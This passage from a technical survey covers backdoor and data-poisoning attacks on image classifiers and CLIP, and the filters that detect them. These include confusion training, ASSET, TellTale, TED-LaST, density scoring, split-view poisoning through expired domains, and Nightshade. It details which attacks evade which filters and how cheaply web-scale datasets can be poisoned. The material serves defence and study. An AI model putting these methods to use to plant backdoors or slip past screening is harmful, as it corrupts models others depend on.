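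The attack also matches each poison's features to those of its original image, not to those of clean images in the target class. A marked frog labelled "bird" would therefore have the features of an ordinary frog. In the attacker's network, it would stand out among the birds and have frogs as neighbours, a mismatch that Deep k-NN detects. Qi and colleagues achieve a different kind of stealth, with poisons that sit among clean images with the same label.

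Not every stealthy poison transfers poorly. Qi and colleagues' poisons blended in with clean images in networks trained from scratch, because their effect comes from the combination of triggers and labels rather than from pixel changes computed for one network. Gradient-matching poisons also worked on new networks.

The main test of TR did not include Qi and colleagues' attacks, but two of the ten attacks it did include, like theirs, used some marked images with correct labels. These were WaNet, the warping attack, and Dynamic, which gives every image its own trigger. On a smaller network, TR reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.33% and Dynamic's to 1.06%, but the rates were between 65% and 86% when the side branch had one layer block more or one fewer. Zhu and colleagues suggest making the side branch proportional to the main network and adjusting it for new attacks. A defender who doesn't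 know whether there is an attack has no obvious way to make that adjustment.

### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

The failures so far concern particular filters, and a better filter might succeed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that there is a limit for all of them. Their argument, mentioned briefly at the start, has three premises:

1. What makes something a backdoor is its effect. Training on certain images makes the model respond to a pattern, while its performance on clean images hardly changes.
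2. A natural feature can have the same effect, and an attacker can use a pattern that could plausibly occur in the data anyway.
3. The detector sees only the images and labels, and makes no assumptions about how clean data or attacks look.

Suppose two collections are identical, but an attacker added the pattern to one and it occurred by chance in the other. A detector that meets the third premise must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

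The second premise has some experimental support. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Cats in hats are unusual, but a collection of pet photographs might well contain some. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet data classify the picture as "tennis ball". Earlier work that they cite found the same effect with antlers and the class "deer" in CIFAR-10.

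The tennis ball is the weakest of these examples because the picture does contain a tennis ball, so the model's answer is arguably correct. A frog with antlers is a better example because it is still a frog.

The premise is much less convincing for some attacks than for others. Honest suppliers do mislabel images, but they rarely label 150 frogs and lorries "bird" when all of them have the same patch. A defender who uses this fact assumes that most labels in clean data are right and that errors don't follow a trigger. The argument allows for such assumptions, and this one is fairly safe. Clean-label backdoors with natural-looking triggers are harder to defend against, because the defender has to assume something about how often the trigger appears in clean data, such as how often cats are pictured wearing hats.

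The third premise rarely holds in practice. A defender may know who supplied each image and when, have an older copy of the collection, or be able to ask a photographer about the hats. An investigator can use this information to distinguish two cases that look identical in the data. This doesn't refute the argument, but it limits "impossible to detect" to programs that have only the images.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests an objection to the first premise. Its backdoors work only for someone with the key, while anyone can exploit a natural weakness, so two models can behave alike on every test and still differ in who can abuse them. This distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature, but it doesn't help a defender who screens images, because the trainer plants these backdoors and the paper argues that nobody else can find them.

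If a model must not mistake a frog with antlers for a deer, that error is a problem whether or not somebody planted the pattern that causes it, and the developer can test for it. The pattern's origin matters when the developer has to decide whether to trust the supplier or whether to delete the images.

If every defence needs an assumption, it helps to know which one a given defence makes. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups:

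| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons and clean images separate in feature space | The attacks by Qi and colleagues |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | Larger natural-looking triggers, such as hats |
| Training on poisons does not improve accuracy on clean images | Some clean-label backdoors, whose images still show the right class |
| Every feature the model needs occurs in more images than the attacker can poison | Ordinary collections, where many useful features are rare |

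The last assumption allows a defence to guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. Khaddaj and colleagues note that, in practice, such guarantees cover only a limited number of poisoned examples if the model is to remain accurate.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the collection. To define strength, they write g(k) for the model's average output on images with a feature when exactly k other images with that feature are in the training set. The output measures how clearly the model favours the given label. The strength is then

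s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. Another picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes little. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, changed the labels of those images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the collection. Few defenders could afford that, so their actual detector uses an approximation.

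They chose this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. If some other feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a detector would have no reason to flag the trigger first. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know how the model can be abused, but it is less satisfactory for one who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest, because a planted trigger is evidence of dishonesty even if a natural feature is stronger. An attacker can also deliberately weaken the trigger's effect in the training set, as Qi and colleagues did with correctly labelled marked images, and then use a stronger trigger on the finished model.

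## Filters that watch how a model learns or processes each image

Even if a poisoned image's late-layer features are close to those of clean images, training on it must still make the network respond to the trigger. Several filters look for signs of this. Some record each image's loss during training, and others train a network that responds differently to poisoned and clean images. One tracks each image through all the layers instead of examining a single layer.

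Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that most feature filters don't take advantage of the defender's control over training. The defender can train any number of networks in any way, and the attacker can't intervene after handing over the images. A network used only for screening doesn't need to be accurate, as long as it makes the poisoned images stand out.

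The choice of network can also help a filter catch poisons. Qi and colleagues ran SPECTRE on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the blended and patch attacks from the previous section that avoid forming a separate group in feature space. With a standard 18-layer network, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poisons and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poisons in CIFAR-10, compared with 6.9% and 0% in the earlier tests. Those tests used a network with about a fortieth as many weights, which may explain much of the difference. On traffic signs, however, SPECTRE caught no poisons from either attack, even with the larger network.

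### Loss early in training

Networks often learn triggers quickly, so an early-loss scan flags the images with the lowest losses after a few passes through the suspect collection. The scan needs no trusted set and takes much less computation than a full training run. Anti-backdoor learning, a training method, isolates some likely poisons this way and then uses them to weaken the backdoor.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested the scan as a filter against seven backdoors in CIFAR-10. The scan caught 60.4% of the poisons on average, but it caught 85.4% of images with a simple patch, 28.1% of those with WaNet's warp and none of the 25 images from Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor. The published rates imply that the scan flagged 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons in each test. A real defender would not know how many poisons there were.

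Catching most of the poisoned images did not always stop the attack. With a blended trigger in 5% of the collection, the scan caught 93.4% of 2,500 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time after retraining. That detection rate implies that 165 poisoned images remained, yet Pan and colleagues also report 1,023 for what seems to be the same test, so one of the figures may be wrong. Both are well above the roughly 30 poisoned images that they found could keep a backdoor working more than 30% of the time.

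In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues plotted the losses to see why such scans fail. With an ordinary patch backdoor, the loss on poisons was always lower than on clean images. With a source-specific backdoor, where the network has to recognise the frog as well as the trigger, the losses overlapped and were often higher on the poisons. With Narcissus, the loss on poisons was always higher, so a search for low losses would rank them among the cleanest images.

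### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues propose a way to stop a network from recognising clean images while leaving its response to the trigger intact. Their method, confusion training, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect collection in the ordinary way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches. One batch comes from the suspect collection with its own labels, and the other comes from a trusted set with random wrong labels.
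3. After each round, set aside the suspect images with the highest losses and continue with the rest, so that poisons make up a growing share.
4. Flag an image if the final network still predicts the label that came with it.

The loss for each pair of batches is

L = [L(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) L(trusted images, wrong labels)] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the trusted batch has more influence. Its wrong labels teach the network that looking like a bird is no reason to predict "bird". The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so nothing teaches the network to ignore it. In the end, the network should get most clean birds wrong but still call a marked frog "bird", as its label says.

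The wrong labels change at every step, because the network could memorise fixed ones. They also never include the correct label. With ten classes, a network that guessed at random would match the labels of 10% of clean images, and excluding the correct label pushes the rate below that. To reduce false positives further, the method flags images only in classes that a clustering test identifies as possible targets. The defender doesn't need to label the trusted images, since the network from the first step can supply good enough labels.

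Qi and colleagues tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on German traffic signs, mostly at the lowest poison rate that kept each attack effective. In every test, confusion training caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned images and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. The tests included Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and a source-specific backdoor, all designed to defeat feature filters.

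The filter needs a fairly large trusted set. The main tests used 2,000 images, but with 250, the filter flagged up to 21.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and caught only 84.3% of the Adap-Patch poisons. A small trusted set represents the clean images less well, so the wrong labels disrupt less of what the network has learned about them.

Confusion training also depends on the type of network. It worked reliably with two of the four types that Qi and colleagues tried, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. They suggest that the method needs a network that is easy to train. It also takes more computing time than an early-loss scan, because the defender trains one network normally and then continues for several rounds.

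Confusion training fails most clearly on Narcissus, where it caught none of the 25 poisons in the test by Pan and colleagues. They explain that the Narcissus trigger is closely tied to the features of the target class. Training on wrong labels that makes the network ignore the features of a bird probably makes it ignore such a trigger as well.

It can also fail at very high poison rates. When half of CIFAR-10 carried a backdoor, it missed all 25,000 poisons, whereas with only 25 poisons it missed one or two. Pan and colleagues suspect that its settings suit only lower rates. This failure should matter less in practice, because reviewers would soon notice dirty-label poisons that common.

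### Opposed objectives in ASSET

Pan and colleagues designed ASSET, which also uses a trusted set without labels. It trains a detector network with two opposed objectives, one on the trusted images and one on the suspect collection. In the basic version, the detector's weights are

θ* = argmin over θ of [average of V(x) over trusted images − average of V(x) over suspect images]

where V(x) = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))². Here fᵢ(x) is the detector's score for class i, f̄(x) is the average score over all k classes, and V measures how much the scores differ.

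The first objective makes the detector give every class a similar score for a trusted image. The second pushes the class scores apart for suspect images. Most suspect images are clean and resemble the trusted ones, so the two objectives roughly cancel out for them. Nothing in the trusted set resembles a poison, so only the second objective affects the poisons, and their class scores end up far apart. If the collection has labels, ASSET uses the ordinary loss for the second objective, which works faster.

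This basic version has trouble when poisons are rare, because a batch may contain few or none, and when the network learns the backdoor slowly. In slow cases, the detector trains for so long that it memorises all the images, clean ones included. The full method therefore adds a step that concentrates the poisons:

1. Train a network on the suspect collection in the ordinary way.
2. For each pair of trusted and suspect batches, train a very small classifier on that network's outputs to tell the two batches apart.
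3. Keep only the suspect images that this classifier is most confident about. It should be unsure about clean images, because they occur in both batches.
4. Apply the second objective to those images alone.
5. After training, compute the detector's loss on every suspect image. Leave out the highest half, fit a bell curve to the rest, and flag every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve.

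The last step adapts to the number of poisons, so the defender doesn't have to guess that number, but it assumes that less than half the collection is poisoned. The small classifier is quick to train, but ASSET has to retrain it for every batch, in addition to training two full networks.

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect detection to succeed. The smallest possible error for a detector that separates two groups is ½(1 − D), where D is the total variation distance between them. If the groups share no images, D is 1 and a perfect detector must exist. This isn't very reassuring, because the argument gives no method for finding that detector. It also depends on poisons never occurring naturally, which is doubtful for triggers such as the hats described earlier.

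The table shows how ASSET and confusion training performed in their tests on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poison rate | Confusion training: poisons caught | Confusion training: clean images flagged | ASSET: poisons caught | ASSET: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 5% | 99.0% | 3.7% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Blended picture | 5% | 98.1% | 4.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| WaNet's warp | 10% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
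| ISSBA, a faint trigger that differs for every image | 1% | 96.6% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 1% | 100% | 9.0% | 96.2% | 0.8% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label, hidden trigger) | 1% | 95.2% | 5.4% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 0% | 5.5% | 92.0% | 0.3% |

On average, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poisons and confusion training caught 83.5%, but the whole gap comes from the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, confusion training caught slightly more than ASSET (97.5% compared with 96.4%), although it flagged about three times as many clean images. Confusion training had only 1,000 trusted images in these tests, half its usual number, which may have hurt its results.

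ASSET worked well whether there were few or many poisoned images. In ten tests with between 25 and 25,000 poisoned images, it missed at most 17 in any test.

ASSET also worked when developers retrained an existing network. Pan and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlap more in the feature space of such a network, which makes feature filters less effective. They tested a hidden-trigger backdoor on a network with only its last layer retrained. ASSET caught 95.6% of the poisons and flagged 0.3% of the clean images, while SPECTRE caught 74.4% and flagged 4.0%.

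### Loss curves in TellTale

An early-loss scan uses one moment in training. TellTale, the filter proposed by Gao and colleagues, uses many, and needs no trusted set:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the loss on every image after each pass.
2. Discard the part of each loss curve before training levels off. In one test with 120 passes, this left the curves from the 93rd pass onwards.
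3. Compress each curve with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise sequences and rebuild them from the summary.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the summary as a sum of waves.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Flag the images that lie apart from the main group.

For a summary with values z₀ to z_{T−1}, the transform is

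Z_k = Σ_t z_t e^(−2πikt/T)

The size of Z_k gives the amplitude, or strength, of wave k, and the angle of Z_k gives the wave's phase, or position. TellTale uses both amplitude and phase.

TellTale worked better when it used only the late part of the curve, catching 96% of the Narcissus poisons instead of 84% and flagging 0.61% of the clean images instead of 4.34%. Gao and colleagues explain that the network learns clean images and the backdoor as two separate tasks, and that the difference between them is clearer once training has settled.

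The reason the Fourier transform helps is less clear. Without it, detection in one test fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%. But a Fourier transform alone only scales the distances between sequences by a constant factor, so it can't make two groups easier to separate. The benefit probably comes from splitting the result into amplitude and phase. Some of it may also come from the change of scale, because DBSCAN's results depend on its radius, which Gao and colleagues kept the same in all their experiments.

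The TellTale paper's abstract reports that the method always caught at least 95.52% of the poisons and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean images. Most of the image tests fit those figures, but not all. TellTale caught 95.33% of the Adap-Blend poisons while flagging 1.97% of the clean images, and it flagged 1.24% of a clean collection, or about 620 of 50,000 images.

In the Narcissus test, TellTale found 24 of 25 poisons but also flagged about 305 clean images. Only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned, so a reviewer would have trouble picking them out.

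Gao and colleagues also looked at TellTale's mistakes. It missed 67 of 2,500 WaNet poisons. The backdoored network did not classify 40 of these as the target class, so it had apparently not learned the trigger from them. They conclude that the missed poisons have no backdoor effect, but this evidence doesn't cover the other 27. They report detection rates but not whether the attacks still work after retraining. In the same test, TellTale flagged 104 clean images, of which the network misclassified 61. These 61 may be unusual or accidentally mislabelled.

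Most of TellTale's computing time goes into a full training run, which took 120 passes for most attacks on CIFAR-10 and 400 for Narcissus. A developer who is going to train a network anyway can record the losses with little extra computation. The method also worked on Tiny ImageNet, where it caught at least 98.4% of the poisons from two simple backdoors and flagged at most 0.12% of the clean images.

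### How the three compare

Gao and colleagues compared TellTale with ASSET and confusion training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of poisons caught, followed by the share of clean images flagged:

| Test | Poison rate | Confusion training | ASSET | TellTale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 90.7% / 1.5% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Source-specific backdoor | 2% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 73.4% / 37.5% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
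| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 65.3% / 24.6% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| Clean collection | 0% | – / 6.6% | – / 37.0% | – / 1.2% |

ASSET's result on the clean collection is its most serious weakness, because most collections that a curator screens are probably clean. If ASSET flags a third of a supplier's images, that is not evidence that the supplier did anything wrong. Gao and colleagues say that ASSET assumes the data are poisoned. When the data are clean, its concentration step may select clean images and push their scores apart. This explanation seems incomplete, because ASSET flagged only 1.5% of the clean images when the collection held just 25 Narcissus poisons, and most batches in that test probably contained no poison either.

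Confusion training did worse on clean data here than in a test by its designers, Qi and colleagues, where it flagged 2.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Gao and colleagues write that the designers did not explicitly test it on clean data, but Qi and colleagues report this result. A smaller trusted set could explain the difference, since the rate rose to 12.5% when Qi and colleagues used only 250 trusted images.

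TellTale beat ASSET on Narcissus by only about one image, since each of the 25 poisons accounts for four percentage points. It beat confusion training by less than two points on the source-specific backdoor and Adap-Blend, but flagged far fewer clean images.

All these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a filter of their own. The designers of confusion training had also worked on Adap-Blend, and ASSET's designers had worked on Narcissus, so each group had reason to build a filter that could catch its own attack. Gao and colleagues had an interest in finding faults in these filters, but still found that each caught over 90% of the poisons from its designers' attack, which makes their results useful confirmation. The other two groups' papers are older than TellTale, so they offer no such confirmation of its figures.

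None of the attacks in these comparisons was designed to evade the filter it was tested on. Qi et al. and Pan et al. consider such attackers separately, but Gao et al. report no attack designed against TellTale. Adap-Blend targets filters that use position in feature space, so TellTale's success against it is weak evidence that TellTale would catch an attacker who tries to make the loss curves look normal.

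### Following an image through the layers

When a backdoored network classifies a marked frog as a bird, the frog may be among birds in the last layer, but it probably wasn't in the early layers. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use this in *TED-LaST* to improve their earlier method, TED. At each layer l, the defender sorts a set of reference images by their distance from the image under test, x, and records the rank K_l(x) of the closest one from the predicted class. If the prediction is "bird" and the nearest reference image is a bird, the rank is 1.

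For a clean bird, the ranks in five successive layers might be 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. For a marked frog, they might be 40, 35, 20, 3 and 1. Both images end up next to a bird, but the frog has moved much further. Mo and colleagues measure this as

CTD(x) = Σ |K_{l+1}(x) − K_l(x)|

which is 3 for the bird and 39 for the frog. They use this distance to show that poisons behave differently. The filter itself uses the full list of ranks:

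1. Collect 200 clean, correctly labelled images from each class.
2. Give each layer a weight between 0 and 1, according to how well it separates the predicted class from the others.
3. Multiply each rank by its layer's weight.
4. For each class, learn which lists of weighted ranks are normal for clean images and set a threshold that about 5% of them exceed.
5. Flag an image if its list exceeds the threshold for its predicted class.

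TED used one detector for all classes, so a poisoned image could pass by resembling clean images from any class. Using a separate detector for each class makes this harder.

Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on CIFAR-10 networks with Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch backdoors. They report precision and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of poisons caught. These figures imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of the Adap-Blend poisons and 91% of the Adap-Patch poisons, compared with 57% and 70% for TED. They also designed harder attacks that combine several known tricks, such as using only part of the trigger in training and giving one trigger several target classes. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST caught about 80%. These attackers planned for filters in general but did not adjust their poisons to imitate the ranks of clean images.

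TED-LaST's reported precision of about 94% comes from a test with 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images. If 150 of 50,000 images were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, TED-LaST would catch about 140 poisoned images and flag about 3,000 clean ones, for a precision below 5%.

The tests also used images given to an already trained network, not the images it was trained on. A network may process its training images differently from new ones, so these results may not carry over to screening a training set. Clean-label poisons may also be harder to detect, because a marked image of a real bird can be close to other bird images in both the first and last layers, and its position may not change much in between. TED-LaST might still detect the backdoor later, when someone gives the finished model an image of a frog with the trigger.

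The method requires no extra training if the developer already has a trained network. The defender has to compute distances to the reference images at every layer, and needs more reference images as the number of classes grows. German traffic signs, with 43 classes, require 8,600 labelled images.

### Choosing a filter

TellTale seems the most practical of these filters when there is no trusted set. For a curator who has a trusted set, confusion training is a reasonable second check because it works very differently from TellTale. All the tests above used backdoors, so they don't show that any of these filters can find targeted poisons, such as those made by gradient matching.

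| Method | Needs a trusted set? | Handles clean-label backdoors? | Known failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-loss scan | No | Some: it caught 87% of label-consistent poisons but no Narcissus poisons | Misses most WaNet poisons; unreliable against source-specific backdoors |
| Confusion training | Yes, 2,000 images in the main tests, labels not needed | Most, but it caught only 0% to 12% of Narcissus poisons | Narcissus; very high poison rates; some types of network |
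| ASSET | Yes, about 1,000 images, labels not needed | Yes, it caught 92% to 97% in three attacks | Flagged 37% of a clean collection; weak against source-specific backdoors and Adap-Blend |
| TellTale | No | Yes for Narcissus, the only clean-label attack tested | Flagged 1% to 2% of clean images in some tests; no test against an attacker who knows the method |
| TED-LaST | Yes, 200 labelled images per class | Doubtful for training images | Not tested as a filter for training sets; flags about 5% of clean images |

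## Screening web-scale collections of images and captions

Most of the tests so far used collections of at most about a million images, each with a label from a fixed list. CLIP and image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from far larger collections of web pictures with captions. One public example, LAION-400M, has 408 million image-caption pairs.

Captions are free text, so images of birds may have captions as different as "Our feeder this morning" and "robin, Kent, 2014", with no shared class label. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn need classes, so a defender would have to create them first. Full human review is also impractical. At 3.3 seconds per image, one reviewer would need about 374,000 hours to check LAION-400M, or nearly 190 years of full-time work. Attackers may also need to poison a much smaller share of the data. Most of the backdoors described so far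 used poison rates between 0.3% and 10%, but 0.01% can be enough for CLIP.

### Buying expired domains

Publishers of these collections usually release a list of web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that the pictures can change in the meantime. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, which the researchers call split-view poisoning.

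"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that, in each of ten collections, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year or less by buying expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even new collections are vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it and domains had expired in that time.

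An attacker who buys domains that host a dataset's images can't edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and training a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The captions were written for the original images, so a reviewer who saw a replacement could notice the mismatch.

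To find out whether people still download these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per collection and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign of actual poisoning. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million image-caption pairs, they looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since release. Only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it belonged to a domain reseller serving advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the domains with changed images.

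### Checking file hashes

The direct remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of a file changes. When collecting each picture, the publisher computes its hash and adds the hash to the list. The downloader computes the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the publisher hashed the files before the attacker took over the domain.

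The maintainers of six collections, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But hashes only help people who check them, and two older face collections show that many download scripts don't. Both collections already had hashes, but for each, only one of the six most popular scripts verified them.

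The check is also wasteful. Of the 3.3 million original CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. Almost all of these probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing or recompression. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits, would keep more of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

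It may be better to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. When Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for domains with both changed files and an apparent new purchase, exact hashes found only two more domains than perceptual similarity did. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. A defender could also check ownership and discard changed images only where the domain has a new owner. This would keep most of the 1.8 million, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

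A related attack targets collections built from scheduled copies of Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the copying program reaches it, so the edit survives in the copy even if a moderator soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. To prevent this, Wikipedia could copy pages in random order, or wait a day and apply moderators' corrections before releasing the copy.

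A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher collected it, so an image that was already poisoned by then will still match. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites, but that would probably exclude most personal photographs. To find poison that was present before collection, the defender has to examine the images.

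### A backdoor from 230 captions

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which place pictures and captions in the same feature space. In each training step, it processes a batch of pairs and learns to put each picture closer to its own caption than to the others. For picture j, the loss is

−log [exp(s_jj / τ) / Σₖ exp(s_jk / τ)]

where s_jk is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ is a scaling factor. A second term does the same for each caption.

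Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested ways to find poisoned samples in CC3M. Dead links limited them to 2.3 million of its image-caption pairs. In the simplest attack, they put a small black-and-white patch on 0.01% of the pictures, about 230, and captioned them with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". The trained model classified every test picture with the patch as a banana. It classified only 17% of clean pictures correctly, which is poor but far better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

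Huang and colleagues measured each filter by its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The early-loss scan had an AUC of 28% on the patch attack and at most 64% on the other attacks with the same type of network. Huang and colleagues suggest that the losses are noisy, because an image's loss depends on which other captions are in its batch.

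Cognitive Distillation, a filter that looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the network's output, had an AUC above 95% on nearly every attack. But its AUC was 49%, no better than chance, on the clean-label version, where the patch appears only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas.

### Measuring local density

The poisoned images are easier to detect here because they are rare. They share a trigger, so CLIP maps them to their own region of feature space, far from the clean images. If the poison rate is 0.01% and the defender compares one poisoned image with 2,048 images drawn at random, the sample usually contains no other poisoned image, so even the nearest neighbours are far away.

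Write k-dist(q) for the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. This distance alone can serve as a score, but it also flags clean images of unusual subjects. A local-density score instead compares the distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

In a small example, feature space is a line and k is 2. Five ordinary images lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a poisoned image lies at 10. Five clean images of a rare subject lie at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140.

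| Image | Distance to second neighbour | Same distance for its two neighbours | Local-density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image at 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Poison at 10 | 7 | 2 and 1 | ½(7/2 + 7/1) = 5.25 |
| Rare subject at 120 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 1 |

By distance alone, the rare subject looks more suspicious than the poison. The local-density score clears it, because its neighbours are just as isolated.

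Huang and colleagues also tested a refinement called DAO. In a space with many dimensions, a small increase in distance means a large drop in density, so DAO raises each ratio to a power based on the estimated number of dimensions around the neighbour. The two scores gave nearly the same results.

Scoring all 2.3 million images took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. Scoring is fast because it uses random batches; comparing every image with every other would take about 2.6 trillion comparisons. The 15 minutes don't include training the CLIP model that supplies the feature vectors, which takes about 100 processor-hours. A developer who has to train a separate model for screening would therefore use about 100 times as much computation for training as for scoring.

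### What the density scores caught

With ResNet-50, a common image network, the local-density score had an AUC of at least 97% on every attack. The results were worse with a vision transformer, another common type. The table shows how many clean images a defender would have to flag to catch 95% of the poisons:

| Attack | ResNet-50, local density | Transformer, local density | Transformer, distance alone |
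|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
| Blended picture | 0.03% | 62.7% | 0.07% |
| WaNet's warp | 0.30% | 22.1% | 4.8% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 4.4% | 56.1% | 68.9% |
| Patch with correct captions | 11.2% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Targeted poisoning of one picture | 0.06% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Some of the transformer's poor detection results matter little because the attacks rarely worked. The warp succeeded 12% of the time and the patch with correct captions 19%. But the blended picture succeeded 96% of the time, and the simple distance detected it far better than the density score did. Huang and colleagues recommend screening the data with ResNet-50 and then training whatever network the developer wants.

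For the patch attack, flagging 0.25% of the clean images yields about 5,750 of them along with 219 of the 230 poisons, a precision of about 4%. One person could still review all the flagged images in under six hours. If the poisons have correct captions, the defender would have to flag about 258,000 clean images, and a reviewer would struggle to pick out the poisons because their captions match the images.

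Huang and colleagues instead deleted the most suspicious 10% of the collection and retrained. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. An attack using a colour filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and the one with three triggers and different targets worked 15.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that deletion does little harm because much of the collection is junk, such as placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available" that still have their old captions. However, a model with 17% accuracy may be too weak to show what it has lost on rare subjects.

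The scores also worked at much higher poison rates than expected. At 5%, a batch of 2,048 should contain about 100 poisons, enough to fill all 16 neighbours that the score uses, yet the AUC was still 99.9%. So a lack of other poisons nearby can't fully explain why the scores work. Perhaps the poisons are also more spread out than clean images. At 10%, the AUC dropped to 63%, but using 256 neighbours restored it to nearly 100%.

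Detection was less reliable on other collections. The patch attack's AUC was 93.7% on RedCaps. With correct captions, the AUC was about 89% on both RedCaps and a collection of 12 million image-caption pairs.

Huang and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade the score, training CLIP to make the poisoned images look less isolated, but this made them easier to find. The attack also required control of the training, which someone who only supplies pictures doesn't have. Huang and colleagues don't report testing the more realistic approach of varying the trigger or adding pictures that contain the trigger but have correct captions. Qi and colleagues defeated filters on labelled data this way.

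### A backdoor made of birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran their filter on CC3M without adding any poisons. The most suspicious images included many similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". CC3M has 798 of them, about 0.03% of its pairs. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match other pictures to this caption. The pattern they found worked on 92% of test pictures, and a similar search on a public model trained on other web data produced one that worked on 99%.

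They call this an unintentional backdoor. For comparison, they searched for patterns that would make CLIP label an image as a great white shark, and the two they found worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random noise. An image with a cake pasted onto it also does contain a cake, so matching it to a cake caption is reasonable. Still, 798 near-copies with the same caption are worth removing whether or not anyone planted them.

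### Nightshade

Some people who put altered images online are artists who don't want developers to train on their work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for this purpose, aimed at text-to-image generators, which learn from captioned pictures how to depict each word.

The tool alters a picture of a dog so that a generator's image network represents it as something else, such as a cat. It looks for a change δ that minimises

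‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖², subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) ≤ p

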